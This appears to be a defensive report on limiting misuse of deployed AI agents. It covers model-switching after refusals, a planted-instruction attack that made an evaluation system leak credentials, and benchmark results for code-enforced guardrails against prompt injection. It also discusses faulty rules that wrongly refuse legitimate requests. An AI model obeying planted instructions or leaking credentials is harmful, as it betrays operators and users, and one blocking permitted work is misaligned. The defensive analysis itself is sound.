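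An attacker may also switch to another model after a refusal. One operator in the Talos logs abandoned a model that refused and finished the job with an uncensored one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that an operation may use different models at different stages. The company whose model refused may count the refusal as a success for its safeguards, even though the attack went ahead.

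### How much applies to a narrow deployment

Nearly all the attackers in these reports used general-purpose assistants or programming tools. Those products are meant to help with tasks like writing network software, so the attackers had to get past rules against harm but not limits on subject. The shop's assistant could refuse a request for malware simply because it is a request for code, without working out what the code is for.

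The same applies to a Russian buyer who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. Each request, such as a price enquiry or a tender document, was mundane, and Anthropic describes such activity as particularly hard to identify. But a shop's customer service assistant would have no reason to handle any of these requests. A narrow scope would rule out most of the misuse these reports describe, provided the assistant keeps to it. Several models in *OffTopicEval* failed to do so after someone reworded the question.

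False claims are a problem for narrow deployments too. A shop assistant that accepts a false "this is my account" makes the same mistake as a coding assistant that accepts a false "this is my server". The password resets at Meta remain the closest real example. The reports on general-purpose assistants make it more plausible that such claims often work against narrow deployments, but they cannot show how often, because a shop can check claims against its customer records and a coding assistant has no such records for a stranger's server.

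Anthropic's report also describes an attack by Russian-speaking criminals on an AI system that a company used only to run evaluations. The criminals planted instructions in the system, and it gave them the credentials it held, including keys to models from several AI developers. Within about four days, they had tried similar attacks on roughly thirty AI companies. They hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed. The damage at the first company, itself an AI company, was greater because the evaluation system had access to its production keys.

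## Limits that do not depend on how a request looks

The same planted instructions would have gained the criminals far less if the evaluation system had held only test keys, even without a classifier. Operators can reduce the value of a convincing request by restricting what the AI system does, keeping strangers' text from steering it, or reserving its more dangerous abilities for people whose identity they have checked.

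### Rules enforced by ordinary code

A symbolic guardrail is a fixed rule that ordinary program code applies to a tool call before the call takes effect. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code can check whether the customer owns it and reject the call if not, however the customer words the request. The rule has to be outside the model because models are poor at limiting themselves. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models that had to manage their own tool privileges, and crafted injections succeeded in an average of 79% of cases in one agent design and 91% in another.

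Hong and colleagues studied how much of a written policy such rules can cover. They used policies for an airline's support agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. The policies contained 126 requirements on the agent's behaviour, and the researchers judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%), including 88 that need only simple checks. The share was 86% for the airline and car policies together and 60% for the medical policy, which language models had written for the study.

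Most of the remaining requirements concern tone, invented information, the order of a procedure or common sense. Under the airline's policy, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code cannot determine what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues mention a cruder rule that allows compensation only when the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but an honest customer would have to know the exact word to be compensated.

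They then ran the agents with and without the rules in code, leaving the full policy in the system prompt both times.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without code | Tasks completed without code | Tasks completed with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

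With the rules in code, no run could break them, because the code that defines a violation also blocks it. The informative result is therefore the effect on task success, which rose in every case, although many developers expect such rules to reduce it. The gains for the car and medical assistants are statistically significant, but the airline agent's gain could be chance, since it had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that success rose because a blocked agent gets an error message explaining the problem and can try something else, whereas an unblocked one finishes with the wrong result.

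In another 50 medical tasks, a simulated user tried to make the agent break a rule. Without the code, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62% of these tasks. An older version of the agent, with two general-purpose tools instead of eight specific ones, did so in 78%, so narrower tools seem to help even before anyone adds a rule.

A rule can fail if the facts it checks are wrong. In the airline test, the rule compares the ticket's owner with the customer identity that the agent supplies, so someone who convinces the agent that he is the owner passes the check. The shop can avoid this by taking the identity from the login, which the conversation cannot change.

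### Two permission systems under attack

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that automatically turns a written policy into rules. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules, and ordinary software repairs or discards the ones that cannot work. A gate then checks every tool call against the remaining rules within microseconds, without using a model. The gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so if an injection persuades the agent that the user has approved a transfer, the gate still has no record of an approval.

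The researchers tested NOMOS on the airline and retail agents of τ²-Bench. Among calls that changed something, the share that broke a rule in the researchers' reference set fell with NOMOS from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. The 66.3% figure assumes that every change needs its own "yes" from the customer. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the starting figure is 36.8%. Task success improved for the airline agent, most clearly when it had to succeed in several repeated runs, and did not change significantly for the retail agent.

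These rates cover only the clauses that someone encoded. The software extracted rules from eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. A clause missing from both the rules and the reference set is neither enforced nor counted.

*Progent* (2025) presents a system that enforces permissions in code. In its automatic version, a language model writes the permissions for each user request. In the paper's own tests on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, this version cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the same small open model.

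| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The comparison comes from the developers of NOMOS and includes only 16 banking tasks, so the difference between the two systems in the last column could be chance. Most of Progent's failures occurred when the user asked the agent to pay a bill but did not name the recipient's account. Permissions derived from such a request cannot specify the account, so a payment to the attacker passes. NOMOS takes its rule from the bank's policy, which allows payments only to recipients that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history.

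The zero for NOMOS means that no money reached the attacker's account. In 8 of the 288 attacked sessions, the injection still led the agent to pay someone already in the user's history. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 sessions, and the payments totaled $41,250. The gate correctly allowed these payments under its rules because the recipients were known. Yu and colleagues say that preventing them would require a rule that ties each payment to a request for that payment, which they have not tested.

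Progent's remaining failures in its own tests were similar. Its permissions blocked nearly all the attacks that did not fit the user's task, and most of those that still succeeded imitated legitimate use, with tool calls that looked closely related to the task. *Progent* describes these calls as hard even for a person to identify without knowing in advance which calls to trust.

### Separating instructions from data

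*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) traces the danger of injections to the way developers usually build agents. At each step, the model receives everything, including text from strangers, and can call any of its tools. Whoever controls part of that text may therefore gain control of all the tools.

Some designs separate an agent's plan from the untrusted text it reads. In CaMeL, the best known, the user's request alone determines the plan, before the agent reads anything untrusted. Text it reads later can supply values for the plan but cannot add steps. If a customer asks a shop's assistant to summarise the reviews of a kettle, the plan includes no refund, and a review containing instructions to issue one can at most spoil the summary. This is less restrictive than removing the refund tool from any assistant that has read a review.

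Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL stopped all attacks with some models, but that agents completed fewer tasks with it. Across six model configurations, the task completion rate fell by 3 to 32 percentage points. In the main configuration, it fell from 84% to 77%.

Separation also leaves the values open to manipulation. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and only that file contains the recipient's account number. The user has told the agent to take the number from there, so an attacker can falsify it without adding any instruction. Progent allowed some payments to the attacker, while NOMOS blocked them but also blocked the legitimate payment. To block the attacker's payments and allow the legitimate one, an operator needs independent information about the biller, such as a register of the company's accounts.

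The same difficulty explains why strict rules suit narrow tasks better than open-ended ones. On AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, one version of NOMOS let 15 of 105 attacks through. Repairing one rule stopped all 15, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks depend on names or addresses that the agent finds by reading, and the repaired rule accepted only those the user had given. A shop's AI assistant rarely has to rely on details found this way, because the order number leads to a record the shop itself keeps.

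General-purpose agents also lack policies that code could enforce. In the review by Hong and colleagues, 5 of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents stated checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did.

### A permitted refund to the wrong person

Suppose the shop's refund tool pays at most $50 without approval from staff. The 20 false claims a week that cost the shop $200 each in the earlier example would then cost at most $1,000 in total instead of $4,000, however ordinary they looked. But the thieves might respond by making more claims. To limit the total, the shop also has to limit the number of refunds per account:

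total loss ≤ accounts the attacker controls × refunds per account × cap

If each account is limited to two automatic refunds a month of up to $50 each, someone with 20 stolen accounts can take at most $2,000 a month. This limit does not depend on how well a classifier works. However, honest customers with larger claims have to wait for staff to review them, and staff have the same difficulty as the assistant in telling honest claims from fraudulent ones.

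The cap does not restrict who gets the money, so a $40 refund to the wrong person still passes. Refunding only to the card used for the purchase would help, but the shop will need another route for honest customers who have lost or cancelled that card, and a thief could then claim to have lost it too.

Account recovery consists entirely of such exceptions, because its users have lost their normal way in. The password resets at Meta show how much recovery can depend on one check. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, quotes the company's explanation that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". A bug in separate code kept the system from comparing the email address a person gave with the one on the account. The attacks lasted from around 17 April until early June. Meta initially notified at least 20,225 people, and Europa Press later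 put the number of affected accounts at 34,000 in *La brecha de seguridad en la IA de soporte de Meta* (2026).

Meta's rule was sound, and a reviewer who read only the policy would have approved it. Although that rule failed in practice, the flaw did not expose accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Meta then disabled the chatbot and applied the strictest permission rule available by removing the code that had let it reset accounts.

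### Faulty rules

Code enforces a faulty rule as reliably as a correct one. One clause in the retail policy that Yu and colleagues used requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The language model turned this clause into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. In a test without the software that repairs such mistakes, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

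Other faulty rules work as written but forbid the wrong thing. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded sessions against the rule, which would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful sessions. Operators can test any rule the same way on last month's traffic before switching it on.

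People make such mistakes too. The airline's policy forbids changing flights on basic economy tickets but permits changing cabin. The hand-written reference rule blocked both, as the automatic one did, so comparing them revealed no error. Yu and colleagues found the false refusals only when they examined individual cases. New products and tools give an operator more chances to make such errors, so the rules need testing after every change.

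Replaying honest sessions finds rules that are too strict, but to find rules that are too loose, an operator has to check what an attacker could still do under them. *Sapien* (2026) describes such a test for a system that enforces policies on agents. The test assumes an attacker controls nearly every decision the models make, and counts only the policy itself as a defense. An attack fails if the policy forbids a tool it needs. It succeeds if the policy would allow the benchmark's recorded version of the attack, or if a language model given the policy can find another permitted way to reach the same goal.

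Unlike Wagner and Soto's 2002 search on pH, this test cannot prove that no route exists, because a language model may miss one that does.

### Access for verified users

Fixed rules work poorly when a permitted action and a harmful one differ only in the person's authority, as with a security tester and an intruder. Anthropic therefore offers its strongest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, which share the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos.

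Fable's classifiers block tasks such as penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a client's system, and most biology research. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the newer version's safeguards equally robust.

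Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security work, and the company's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what applicants need. Individuals can get only the lowest level, which covers defensive work, and must show a government photo ID. Penetration-testing firms can apply for the second level with evidence such as an industry accreditation. The third level covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

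Verification is useful because it is harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. In the earlier example of 950 testers and 50 attackers, 8% of the people who claimed permission were attackers once every attacker had learned to make the claim. Suppose instead that 700 of the testers and two of the attackers pass an identity check (these numbers are also invented). Only 0.3% of the verified users are then attackers. Attackers make up 16% of the remaining 298 people, compared with 5% of the original group, which gives the provider a better reason to block those who remain. But doing so would also block 250 honest testers, who may have failed the check because they work alone or lack the right documents.

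An attacker can also steal or borrow a verified identity. The activist who used stolen API keys and the platform that gave scientists access to Claude from unsupported countries both relied on other people's accounts. Several of Anthropic's conditions address this. Organisations at the lowest level must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use long-lived keys. The second level allows up to 75 approved users and the third up to 25. An organisation on Anthropic's own developer platform that exceeds its limit loses programme access in every workspace until it complies. Members may not serve customers through the programme without separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

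These conditions limit how long a stolen key works and make lending easier to notice, but a week of access is enough for many attacks. They also rely partly on the applicants' word. Organisations attest to their own security controls, and an in-house testing team confirms in its application that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. An employee who later probes a network without approval has a genuine identity and sends the same requests as usual.

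Anthropic therefore continues to monitor verified users, who must let it retain their data unless their organisation has an exemption. It prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities at every level. A monitor must still tell testers from attackers within the verified group, where there are fewer attackers but they have more capable tools.

Anthropic also lets business customers outside the verification programme use the stronger model, Mythos 5.2, through Claude Security. According to Pogorelec, this product scans code for weaknesses and tracks whether they have been fixed. Someone who steals such an account can still use the scanner to find weaknesses in code, but cannot use the underlying model freely.
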